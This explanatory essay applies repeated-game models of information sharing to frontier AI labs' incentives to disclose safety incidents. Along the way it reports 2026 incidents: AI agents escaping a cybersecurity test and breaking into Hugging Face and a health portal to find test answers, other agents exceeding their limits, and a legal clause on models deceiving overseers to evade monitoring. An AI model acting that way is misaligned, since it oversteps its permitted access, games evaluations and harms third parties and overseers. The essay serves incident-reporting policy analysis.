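# Repeated-game incentives for frontier AI labs to disclose safety incidents, with a rating body or with beliefs shared among labs

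## What is the disclosure problem, and why treat it as a repeated game?

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. When a model does something harmful or unintended, its lab usually learns of it first, and sometimes nobody else ever does. The disclosure problem arises because reporting such an event hurts the lab, while others get most of the benefit. The lab may lose customers and investors or be sued, and its engineers spend weeks writing up what went wrong. Rival labs can use the report to look for the same fault in their own systems, and the public gets safer products.

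A lab that had to choose only once whether to disclose a safety incident would have good reason to keep quiet. But labs face this choice repeatedly, alongside the same few rivals, and if a lab hides a failure this year, its rivals may share less with it next year. Game theorists call this a repeated game. Under full disclosure, every lab reports every incident it knows of. Whether the prospect of future dealings can make this worthwhile for each lab depends partly on how labs find out that one of them is concealing something. They could accept an outside rating body that publishes its judgement of whether each lab discloses fully, or, without one, tell each other in each period which labs they suspect (belief-sharing).

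### Incidents and near misses

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, wrote that there was still no consensus definition of an AI incident in July 2025. Their working definition includes events that caused real harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. They classify a flaw that has not yet led to any event as a hazard, not an incident. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* limits incidents to actual harms and classifies potential dangers as hazards. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, used the wider definition and counted undesired or unexpected behaviour that "causes or could cause harm".

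The wider usage of "incident" is the right one for disclosure because near misses are the easiest incidents to hide. If a model breaks out of its test environment and an engineer stops it an hour later, no injured person has a reason to complain, and the event leaves only a log file. An incident here is any event in which an AI system, in training, testing, internal use or deployment, causes harm or acts outside its developer's intentions in a way that matters for safety. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) opens with an Anthropic model that filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website during tests. Those filings count as an incident even though the department processed none of them.

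Legal definitions can be much narrower. California's *SB 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but most of its definition covers only harm that has already happened: death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), death or injury after a loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to evade monitoring, even if it has caused no harm, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026), California officials held that a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell short of this threshold. The brief recommends extending reporting duties to near misses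 and to incidents in training, evaluation and internal use.

The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own industry body, is more reluctant to require disclosure. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends voluntary channels for most near misses. The Forum argues that broad mandatory triggers would bury the serious reports and discourage labs from volunteering early warnings. Its members have a stake in this because they would have to do the reporting, but a regulator can certainly receive too many trivial reports.

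### Who receives the report

A lab can tell its rivals, a regulator, or the public and its investors, and the costs and benefits differ with the audience.

Rivals are the ones who can use the technical lessons. The Forum's six members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Members both give and receive information, which depends on trust, and the Forum warns that the exchange quickly loses value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a reciprocity rule to stop free-riding, under which only developers that contribute information receive any. The rule excludes a lab that contributes nothing, but a lab that reports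 nine incidents and hides a tenth would still satisfy it unless somebody discovers the omission.

Labs normally report to a regulator after a defined trigger, and information flows only from the lab to the regulator. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, and from 2027 the state office that receives them must publish only anonymised, aggregated information. Confidentiality reduces the harm a report can do to the lab, but it also makes the report less useful to everyone else. GovAI notes that OpenAI notified the European authorities in the Hugging Face case, but EU rules do not require developers to share the lessons routinely across the industry. Regulators also have to decide whether reporting is mainly for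 learning or for accountability. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely pursue both, since a lab that expects a fine has little reason to volunteer its mistakes.

The public and investors can punish a lab most directly, by taking their money elsewhere. As of September 2026, they had few rights in the United States to be told about incidents. In a Reuters explainer, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if they judge it material to investors, but alarming behaviour in a test may not trigger any rule. In October a White House task force declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately and, Hoefer reports, put a Pentagon official in charge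 of designing a process for doing so. That process would send reports to federal officials, not to shareholders or rivals.

### The choice as a game

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each player's result depends on the other players' choices as well as its own. A payoff is a number that represents how good the result is for a player. A lab's payoff has to combine money, reputation and useful safety knowledge.

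Each of two labs either discloses everything or conceals something. A lab loses 2 by disclosing and gains 3 if the other lab discloses. In each cell of the table, Lab A's payoff comes first.

| | Lab B discloses | Lab B conceals |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A discloses** | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| **Lab A conceals** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

If Lab B discloses, Lab A gets 1 by disclosing and 3 by concealing. If Lab B conceals, Lab A gets −2 by disclosing and 0 by concealing. Concealing is therefore a dominant strategy for Lab A, meaning that it is better whatever Lab B does. Lab B is in the same position, so both conceal and both get 0.

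That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Both labs would prefer to disclose together and get 1 each, but neither can bring that about alone, and if both were disclosing, each would be tempted to conceal. Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma.

The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. Four labs face the same conflict if each loses 2 by disclosing its own incidents and gains 1 from every other lab that discloses. A lab then gains 3 when all three rivals disclose, the same as it gains from its single rival's disclosure in the table.

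### Repetition, patience and monitoring

In the repeated game, the same labs make the same choice every quarter, with no fixed last round. A lab can base its choice on what happened before, for instance by disclosing until another lab conceals and then concealing too. Concealment still saves a lab 2 today, but the lab may lose some of what it would have learned from its rivals later. Repetition therefore gives the lab a reason to weigh the immediate saving against that possible loss.

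How much the later loss matters to a lab depends on its discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight the lab puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 counts as 0.9 now if it comes next quarter and 0.81 if it comes the quarter after. At δ = 0.3, the same payoffs count as 0.3 and 0.09, and a threat about next year has little effect. A lab may have a low discount factor because it needs cash soon, or because it expects the game to end, for example if it thinks one company is about to win the market.

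Nobody can respond to concealment without some sign of it, and a lab that conceals an incident tries to leave none. Game theorists therefore ask what each player sees. Under public monitoring, all labs see the same signal about who has concealed an incident, though the signal may be wrong. If a rating body mistakenly marks down an honest lab, the monitoring is still public, because every lab sees the same rating and knows that the others have seen it too, so they can at least respond together.

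Under private monitoring, each lab receives its own signal and cannot see the others' signals. For example, Lab A might hear from a shared supplier that Lab C hid a failure, while Labs B and D hear nothing. If Lab A responds by withholding its own reports, B and D may conclude that A has started concealing incidents for its own benefit, and retaliate against A instead of C. Belief-sharing is meant to prevent this by having each lab announce its suspicions to all the others.

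### Where the question comes from

For AI, the question goes back to Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). The paper describes the AI industry's safety effort as a collective action problem, in which each party's own interest leads away from what would be good for all of them. A company "cooperates" if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and otherwise "defects". One of the listed conditions that favour cooperation is "low exposure", which means a smaller expected loss for a company that cooperates when the others do not. That loss is the −2 in the table above.

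A year later Brundage and colleagues turned to incidents in particular. They observed that developers have an incentive to report mainly good news, because the organisation that shares an incident bears the downsides while the benefits spread widely. They proposed anonymised reports, a neutral third party that collects them under a non-disclosure agreement, and a secure database. They also conceded the monitoring problem: regular sharing would not prove that a developer had shared every incident, and showing that would take additional mechanisms.

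*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) calls the difficulty "a classic collective action problem" and adds that developers are especially reluctant to disclose incidents when they cannot trust competitors to share similar ones. In the two-lab table, such trust would not change a lab's choice, because concealing gives it a higher payoff even when its rival is certain to disclose. If trust between labs does matter, then either the payoffs differ from those in the table or the labs are thinking about later rounds.

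*Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016, revised 2020) models those later rounds for companies in industry groups whose members voluntarily tell one another about cyber breaches. Earlier theorists had mostly treated such sharing as a one-off decision and proposed audits, sanctions, taxes or rewards to encourage it. Naghizadeh and Liu asked whether the members' continuing relationship could encourage sharing instead. They considered two ways of detecting concealment. One is an independent monitor that publishes its assessments, which corresponds to the rating body for AI labs. The other is a platform on which firms report their private beliefs about each other, which corresponds to belief-sharing among labs.

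### What carries over to AI labs, and what may not

Naghizadeh and Liu proved their results for a stylised set of firms. Applying those results to AI labs is an extrapolation, and some parts of it are more likely to hold than others.

A lab may be the only one that knows what its model did in a test, just as a breached company may be the only one that knows of the breach. Disclosure can also hurt a firm's reputation in both industries. There is some evidence that sharing lessons helps. GovAI reports that limited voluntary investigations of recent incidents identified concrete changes that would make AI systems safer, and the Frontier Model Forum credits its first year of sharing with security and safety improvements at member firms. However, the Forum gives no figures, and its members mostly share information about threats and vulnerabilities, so its account is weak evidence about the value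 of disclosing one's own failures.

With only half a dozen labs, each can watch the others closely, and losing one contributor does enough harm to be a real threat. But in so small a group, engineers at a rival lab could often guess which company an anonymous report came from. That weakens anonymous reporting, one of the main remedies that Brundage and colleagues proposed.

Competition may be a more serious obstacle, because a rival can learn from a report how far ahead the reporting lab is. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, modelled a lab that holds verified evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish it. Publication lets defenders patch their systems, but it also gives a competitor reason to suspect that the lab has made progress, since advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often. If the suspicion is strong enough, the competitor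 may speed up its own research. Advanced labs lose most when this happens, so in the model they withhold their warnings more often. Ding's game has a single round and concerns hazards found through evaluation, so it does not show how labs would report incidents in a repeated game. The mechanism could still apply to incidents, because a report that a model escaped its test environment and broke into another company's servers would also reveal the model's considerable skill. Naghizadeh and Liu count a competitor's gain in sales among the costs of disclosure, and they say their results extend to firms with unequal costs, but their model does not include a cost that varies with progress only the lab itself can see.

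The last difference is who caused the event. A company that reports a cyber breach is usually the victim of an outside attacker, who may well try the same method on its competitors. A lab that reports an AI incident is often describing the conduct of its own product. Customers and courts have more reason to hold that against the lab, which suggests that disclosure hurts it more than it would hurt a breached company. The value of the lesson to other labs is harder to guess. One lab's failure is a warning to all of them if they train their models in similar ways, but rivals may learn very little if the fault came from a peculiarity of one training run.

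## Why would a lab hide an incident if it had to decide only once?

A lab that decides only once can't lose future reports by hiding an incident, so it weighs only the immediate harms and benefits of disclosure. Naghizadeh and Liu first formalize this comparison in a one-period game between firms. Applying their game to AI labs assumes that a lab would rank the possible outcomes in the same order as a firm.

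### The one-period game

There are N labs, and a lab that hides even one incident counts as a concealer. A lab's payoff depends on its own choice, r (1 for disclosing, 0 for concealing), and on z, the number of other labs that disclose. Naghizadeh and Liu write the lab's gain as G(r, z) and its loss as L(r, z).

The gain grows with z. It includes the lessons in other labs' reports, any customers a lab can win from a rival that has admitted a fault, and any trust the lab earns by being candid itself. The loss from disclosing includes the advantage a lab gives up when its warning saves a competitor from the same failure.

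If x labs disclose in total, each discloser hears from x − 1 others and each concealer hears from x. Their payoffs are:

C(x) = G(1, x − 1) − L(1, x − 1) for a lab that discloses

D(x) = G(0, x) − L(0, x) for a lab that conceals

Naghizadeh and Liu make two assumptions about these payoffs. The first, A1, is that D(x − 1) > C(x) for every x from 1 to N, where C(x) is what a lab gets as one of x disclosers and D(x − 1) is what it would get if it alone switched to concealing. Under A1, a lab always does better by concealing, whatever the others do. The second, A2, is that C(N) > D(0) = 0, so every lab does better when all disclose than when none do.

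Under A1 alone, the only Nash equilibrium is the one in which nobody discloses, because each member of any group of disclosers, large or small, would do better by leaving it. A2 makes that equilibrium bad for all the labs. Together the two assumptions define an N-person prisoner's dilemma, which theorists have also used to study union membership and pollution.

In the simplest version, a lab gains a constant G from every other lab that discloses and loses a constant L if it discloses itself. A1 then always holds, and A2 holds if G is greater than L/(N − 1). With four labs, G = 1 and L = 2, the threshold is two thirds, so A2 holds. The payoffs are as follows.

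| Labs that disclose | Each discloser gets | Each concealer gets | Total for the four labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | – | 4 |

The payoffs are the same as in the two-lab table: 1 each if all labs disclose, 3 for a lab that alone conceals, −2 for one that alone discloses, and 0 if nobody discloses. Whatever the others do, a lab gets 2 more by concealing than by disclosing.

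If only three of the four labs disclose, those three break even. Each gains 2 from the other two reports and loses 2 by making its own, so all three would do just as well if nobody disclosed. The fourth lab gets 3 from their reports. One lab can therefore remove the others' whole gain by not disclosing. In a larger group, disclosure still benefits those who disclose when a few labs stay out. With six labs and the same G and L, each lab gets 3 under full disclosure, and each discloser still gets 2 if one lab stays out. The disclosers break even only when three labs stay out.

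### When the lessons overlap

In the table, a third report is worth as much as the first. Naghizadeh and Liu also consider a version in which reports overlap, so each additional one adds less information. The gain is then f(z)G, where f rises with z but more and more slowly.

Suppose that the first report a lab receives is worth 1, the second adds 0.5 and the third adds 0.25. If all four labs disclose, each gains 1.75 from the others' reports, loses 2 by disclosing its own, and ends up at −0.25. All four would then be better off if everyone stayed silent, so A2 fails and the labs are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. Repeating the game would give them no shared gain from disclosure to sustain.

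If the first report is instead worth 1.5 and the next two still add 0.5 and 0.25, full disclosure gives each lab 0.25, which satisfies A2, and the total for the four is 1. But if only two labs disclosed, the total would be higher, at 3, with −0.5 for each discloser and 2 for each concealer. The fourth lab's report lowers its own payoff by 2 and raises the other three labs' combined payoff by only 0.75. Naghizadeh and Liu therefore give a stricter condition, A2′, under which every additional discloser raises the total. The constant-gain example meets A2′ whenever it meets A2, but the example with overlapping reports may not.

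These totals exclude any benefit to the public. If the fourth report were worth more than 1.25 to people outside the labs, it would be worth having even in the last example, but no lab would have any more reason to write it.

Overlap is likely if labs train their models in similar ways. But a second report of the same failure can be worth more than the first if it shows that the fault is general. Theory alone is not enough to tell which of these versions is right.

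### If customers treat silence as bad news

A1 implies that a lab can conceal an incident without consequences, at least for that period. Two economists gave a reason to doubt this in 1981.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but cannot lie. If the seller announces "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by announcing seven. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a silent seller's box is empty. The seller therefore does best to give the exact number. Grossman ruled out any continuing relationship with the buyers to make the case for hiding as strong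 as he could.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and may withhold any of them but may not misreport them. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, which Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", so the salesman discloses everything.

Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose customers could verify how many incidents each lab had last quarter. A lab with none would prove it. Customers would then know that every silent lab had at least one, so a lab with exactly one would publish its count to distinguish itself from labs with more. Labs with two would follow, then labs with three, until only the lab with the most incidents had nothing to gain by disclosing. L(0, z), the cost of concealing, would rise from zero to at least the cost of disclosing, so A1 would fail and the labs would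 disclose everything in a single round, without a rating body or threats.

The argument is weakest in its assumption about what the buyer can verify. Milgrom noted that his buyer can check not only each reported fact but also the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested studying a salesman whose stock of data is random and impossible to verify, but did not do so himself. An AI lab is in much the same position, because it can publish logs to prove that an incident happened but cannot use them to prove that there were no others.

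### When silence has an innocent explanation

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, and Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, analysed the case in which a manager may have no news. Investors cannot tell such a manager from one who is hiding something, so they value every silent firm at the average for the whole silent group. The firms without news raise that average. Managers gain by disclosing news that is better than the average and withholding news that is worse, so unravelling still starts with the best news but stops before it reaches the worst.

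Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, restate the condition that fixes the stopping point. Let q be the probability that a manager has no news, μ the average value of a firm, P the price of a silent firm and F(x) the share of firms worth less than x. If disclosure itself costs nothing, then

q(μ − P) = (1 − q) ∫F(x)dx,

where the integral runs from the lowest possible value up to P. The left side measures how far the firms without news lift the silent group above P, and the right side how far the hiders drag it below. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and half of all managers have no news, P is about 41, and managers with news worse than that keep it to themselves. If only one manager in ten has no news, P falls to about 24. At q = 0 it falls to 0 and everything comes out, as Grossman and Milgrom found.

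Incidents are even easier to hide than bad financial news, because a lab with nothing to report is better than average. Suppose customers value a lab at 100 if it has had no incident. If they know of an incident, they value the lab between 0 and 100 depending on how serious it was, with every value equally likely. If half the labs have had an incident, customers value a silent lab at about 73, so labs publish the mild incidents and hide the serious ones. Customers are less suspicious of silence when incidents are rarer. If only one lab in ten has had an incident, they value a silent lab at about 95, and a lab gains by hiding nearly any incident.

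Allowing for several incidents at once does not fix the argument. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) lists models in which the sender has many pieces of evidence and can show any selection of them. A common theme in these models is that unravelling fails when outsiders do not know how much evidence there is and the sender cannot prove there is no more.

In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye models investors who each have some chance of finding out whether a firm has received news, though not what the news was. Firms withhold less as that chance rises. This suggests that labs would find it harder to conceal an incident if an outsider could establish that something went wrong in a test, even without learning the details.

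The argument so far assumes that customers draw the right conclusions from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which senders could reveal or withhold private information and receivers had to act either way. They also asked both sides about their beliefs. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

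Corporate buyers and fund managers may be more suspicious from the start than participants in experiments. But the need for feedback is a real difficulty for AI, because when a lab reports no incidents for a quarter, its customers learn that it hid one only if the incident later comes out.

### Could candour pay for itself?

Naghizadeh and Liu allow a firm to gain some trust by disclosing, but under A1 that gain never outweighs the loss from disclosure. If T is the value of the trust a lab gains, its net loss from disclosing is L − T. In the four-lab example, A1 still holds when T is 1, which halves the net loss, but fails once T exceeds 2.

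Most of the earlier one-period models that Naghizadeh and Liu review give little reason to expect a reward that large. In 2003, Gordon and colleagues found that firms would not voluntarily keep to a sharing agreement and would need an additional incentive, such as charging one member for the other's losses. In 2015, Laube and Böhme studied mandatory reporting to an authority and found that audits and sanctions improve welfare only under certain conditions, including low disclosure costs.

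Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, were more optimistic. In their model, two competing firms first choose how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then set their prices. Sharing has a "leakage cost", since customers may hear of a firm's breaches and leave. It also raises demand for the other firm, whose customers feel safer knowing it has learned from a competitor. The sharing firm benefits indirectly, because the other firm responds to stronger demand by raising its price, which lets the sharing firm raise its own. Sharing by one firm also leads the other to share more.

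In equilibrium, both firms share some of their information but not all of it. This result depends on Gal-Or and Ghose's assumption that the leakage cost is small compared with the benefit when nobody shares and large compared with it when both share everything. Their model therefore shows how some sharing could benefit firms, but it doesn't establish that it does. The result also does not contradict the central prediction of Naghizadeh and Liu, whose game counts a firm that shares only part of what it knows as concealing. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange looks more like partial sharing than silence or full disclosure.

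The result also holds only if sharing reassures customers. If sharing by one firm makes customers more nervous about the other, both firms in the model share nothing. Gal-Or and Ghose had in mind companies such as security vendors, whose corporate clients like to know that a supplier is pooling its knowledge. A report that one lab's model deceived its operators could easily worry customers instead, since they may suspect that a competitor's model, built in much the same way, would do the same.

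Some evidence suggests that firms do volunteer bad news. Bertomeu and colleagues found a substantial number of negative surprises among managers' voluntary earnings forecasts, which classical models would rule out. They attribute this to disclosure costs that vary from case to case and that only the manager knows. They also show that a positive cost need not stop unravelling, because if disastrous outcomes are common enough, silence looks so bad that firms disclose despite the cost. Earnings forecasts differ from incident reports in that investors eventually see the earnings anyway. Still, the finding suggests that A1 is better understood as a claim about particular incidents than as a fixed trait of an industry, since the same lab may have good reason to disclose some failures and hide others.

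The reward for disclosing may also depend on what rivals do. Suppose a lab gains 3 in trust from disclosing if all three rivals also disclose, because customers would notice a single holdout, and gains no trust otherwise. If its rivals all disclose, the lab gets 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 by disclosing and only 3 by concealing. Full disclosure becomes an equilibrium of the one-period game, though silence remains one too, since a lone discloser still gets −2. The labs would need assurance that the others will disclose, but no punishment would be necessary. Trust between labs would therefore matter even in a single round, which fits what Avin and colleagues observed.

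That escape from the dilemma works only if customers can tell when a lab is withholding incidents. They can see when a lab publishes no incident reports, but not when it leaves one out. A lab that hides only its worst incident therefore earns the same trust as one that discloses everything, and loses less. This makes A1 most plausible for an incident that outsiders are unlikely to discover. A1 is least plausible when the incident will probably come out anyway, because the lab may then suffer much of L later and also lose its reputation for candour.

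## What does disclosure cost, and how often do hidden incidents come out?

A lab gains by hiding an incident only if disclosure would hurt it and it has a fair chance of not being caught. The model represents the harm from disclosure as the disclosure cost, L, and the chance of being caught as the detection rate, α, the probability that an observer flags a lab that is concealing. Naghizadeh and Liu's proofs don't require specific numbers for these, but a judgement about real labs does. The best evidence on L comes from how share prices moved after companies announced cyber breaches. There is little evidence on α beyond the incidents of 2026, several of which became public through someone other than the lab responsible.

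### How an event study works

An event study estimates what a piece of news did to a company's value. It compares the share's actual return with the return it would probably have had without the news. Researchers first take a period before the announcement, often several months long, and estimate how the share usually moves with the market:

R = a + bM + e

R is the share's daily return, M is the market's daily return, a and b are constants, and e is the part of R that the market's return does not explain. The abnormal return on the day of the announcement is R − (a + bM). Suppose a is 0, b is 1.2, and the market falls 1% on the day a company admits a breach. The share should have fallen 1.2%. If it fell 4.2%, the abnormal return is −3%, which is a loss of $3 billion for a company worth $100 billion. Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over two or three days, because news can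 leak early or investors can react late, and then average the totals over many companies.

Averaging across announcements matters because share prices move a lot for unrelated reasons. If those moves have a standard deviation of 3% over one day, or about 4.2% over two, a single company's shares would have to fall more than 8% over two days for the loss to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 50 announcements, an average loss of about 1.2% is enough.

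Even a precise event study overstates L, for two reasons. First, investors usually learn of the incident and its disclosure at the same moment, so the fall in the share price combines the damage done by the incident with the damage done by admitting it. A company that has spent $10 million on repairs, for example, has spent it whether or not it tells anyone. Second, if the news would have come out next year anyway, disclosure only brings the loss forward. A confidential report to rivals or a regulator may not move the share price, so its cost has to be estimated in some other way.

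### What breaches have cost companies

*The Economic Cost of Publicly Announced Information Security Breaches* (Campbell, Gordon and colleagues, 2003) studied a few dozen breaches that American newspapers reported between 1995 and 2000. It found only limited evidence that share prices fell across the whole sample. Shares fell by about 5% on average when a breach exposed confidential information, but there was no significant reaction to other breaches.

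Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004), in *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value*, found a clearer overall effect. Breached companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value, or $1.65 billion each, within two days of the announcement, while companies that sold internet security products gained about 1.4%. The type of breach made no significant difference, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier result. Both samples come largely from the dot-com boom, when share prices were unusually high and breaches were still new.

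The stock market's reaction to breaches seems to have weakened afterwards. *The Impact of Information Security Breaches* (Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2011) extended the data to 2007 and found smaller losses after the terrorist attacks of September 2001 than before them. *The Impact of Information Security Events to the Stock Market* (Spanos and Angelis, 2016) reviewed the literature and found that about three quarters of studies reported a statistically significant effect. That share may be too high, since journals prefer significant results. *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) found a significant loss when attackers took customers' financial information. In those cases, shareholders lost much more than the company's out-of-pocket costs, and the researchers attributed the difference to reputation.

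The cost varies widely with what went wrong, so an average is a poor guide to the cost of the incident a lab would most like to hide. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) came closest to measuring that cost in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*. They compared attacks that companies disclosed themselves with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 0.7% in the month of a voluntary disclosure and by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack came to light.

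Amir and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to selection, with managers disclosing the mild attacks and withholding the severe ones. If disclosing a severe attack would have lowered the share price by 3%, a company that looked only at its share price would gain by hiding the attack whenever the chance of discovery was below 3/3.6, or about 83%. If the difference were instead a penalty for concealment, that threshold would be 0.7/3.6, or about 19%. The two readings lead to very different advice, and we can't tell from share prices alone which is right. The study also estimated that managers disclose an attack once investors already think it about 40% likely. This fits the models of Dye and of Jung and Kwon, in which silence is safest when investors have little reason to suspect anything.

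### Have AI incidents moved share prices?

In February 2023 Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after an advertisement showed its chatbot Bard making a factual error about a space telescope. Commentators blamed the error, but Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before, and investors may have been more worried about the competition. It is impossible to separate the two effects from a single event. The error was also not a safety incident, and Alphabet had not disclosed it voluntarily.

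There is even less evidence for the frontier labs. OpenAI had no listed shares when it disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. Anthropic published its main incident reports between July and October, before it listed its shares on 19 November. By 4 December they had traded for eleven days, too few to establish how they normally move. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day. If its shares have the same 3% daily noise as in the example above, one incident report would have to reduce that value by about $145 billion before an event study could detect the loss. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI researchers work inside companies with much larger businesses, so a reaction to one of their reports would be just as hard to see.

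Nobody appears to have shown that a frontier lab lost market value or customers because it disclosed a safety incident. Anthropic still raised about $81 billion in November from investors who could have read its October report. This suggests that such disclosures aren't ruinous, although nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without them.

### Legal costs

Governments have reacted more visibly than investors. In mid-October, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in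 expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

Fifteen states responded to the Hugging Face breach by demanding that OpenAI preserve evidence, and California's attorney general is reportedly investigating, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. In Australia, where an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would consider criminal charges, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). A detailed incident report can make such cases easier to bring because, as Hoefer points out, it may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which a plaintiff or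 prosecutor needs to establish.

Only some of this belongs in L. The FTC began its investigation in the summer, so Anthropic's October report cannot have started it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when OpenAI came forward. If OpenAI had stayed silent, it would have remained the unidentified culprit in a criminal complaint. After it came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. In that case disclosure may well have lowered the legal cost. Albanese objected both to the break-in and to how long OpenAI took to report it. The second objection is a cost of delay, which a prompt report would have avoided.

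In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The robotaxi then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its report to the federal safety regulator. Three weeks after the accident, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly on the ground that the company had misrepresented safety information. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine, which was small compared with the loss of its driverless business in California.

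Investigating an incident also takes staff time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts of the company's models' activity, followed by a closer review of 9.2 million. OpenAI brought in outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike after the Hugging Face breach. But most of that work went into finding out what had happened and fixing it, and a responsible lab would have to do that work even if it never disclosed the incident.

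### How the incidents of 2026 became public

The table lists the main cases. The delay is the time from the end of the event to its first public account. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that works on AI oversight, and UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute. Epoch AI is a research group that publishes data on AI.

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | Who made it public | Delay |
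|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six cases of misbehaviour by OpenAI models | From October 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI, 16 September | Up to 11 months |
| Intrusion during an Anthropic cyber test | January | Anthropic, in August | Anthropic, 9 September | 7 to 8 months |
| Probes of two American data sites | 25–28 May | Transluce | Transluce, 23 September | 118 days |
| Takeover of a German wiki | 24 May–22 June | Outside researchers; OpenAI staff reportedly knew | Reuters, 4 September | 74 days |
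| Break-in at the Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | Australian government, 24 September | 97 days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | 3 days; 8 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July | Anthropic, in late September | Anthropic, October | 2 to 3 months |
| Agents exceeding their limits in UK AISI tests | 25–28 July | UK AISI | UK AISI, early August | Under 2 weeks |
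| 20 visa applications | May and August | Anthropic | Anthropic, October | Up to 5 months |
| Attacks on Epoch AI's website | October | Unclear who noticed first | Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs, 13 November | 2 to 6 weeks |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) without knowing who had attacked it. The company could report only that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion. The agents were OpenAI's, and they had escaped from a cybersecurity test and gone looking for the answers to it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about whether its own data was safe.

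According to OpenAI's technical report, the company connected itself to the incident on 20 July, after an alert about other activity on its systems led it to a store of stolen Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face then confirmed that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI went public a day later. By then, secrecy was unlikely to work because Hugging Face already had evidence pointing to OpenAI.

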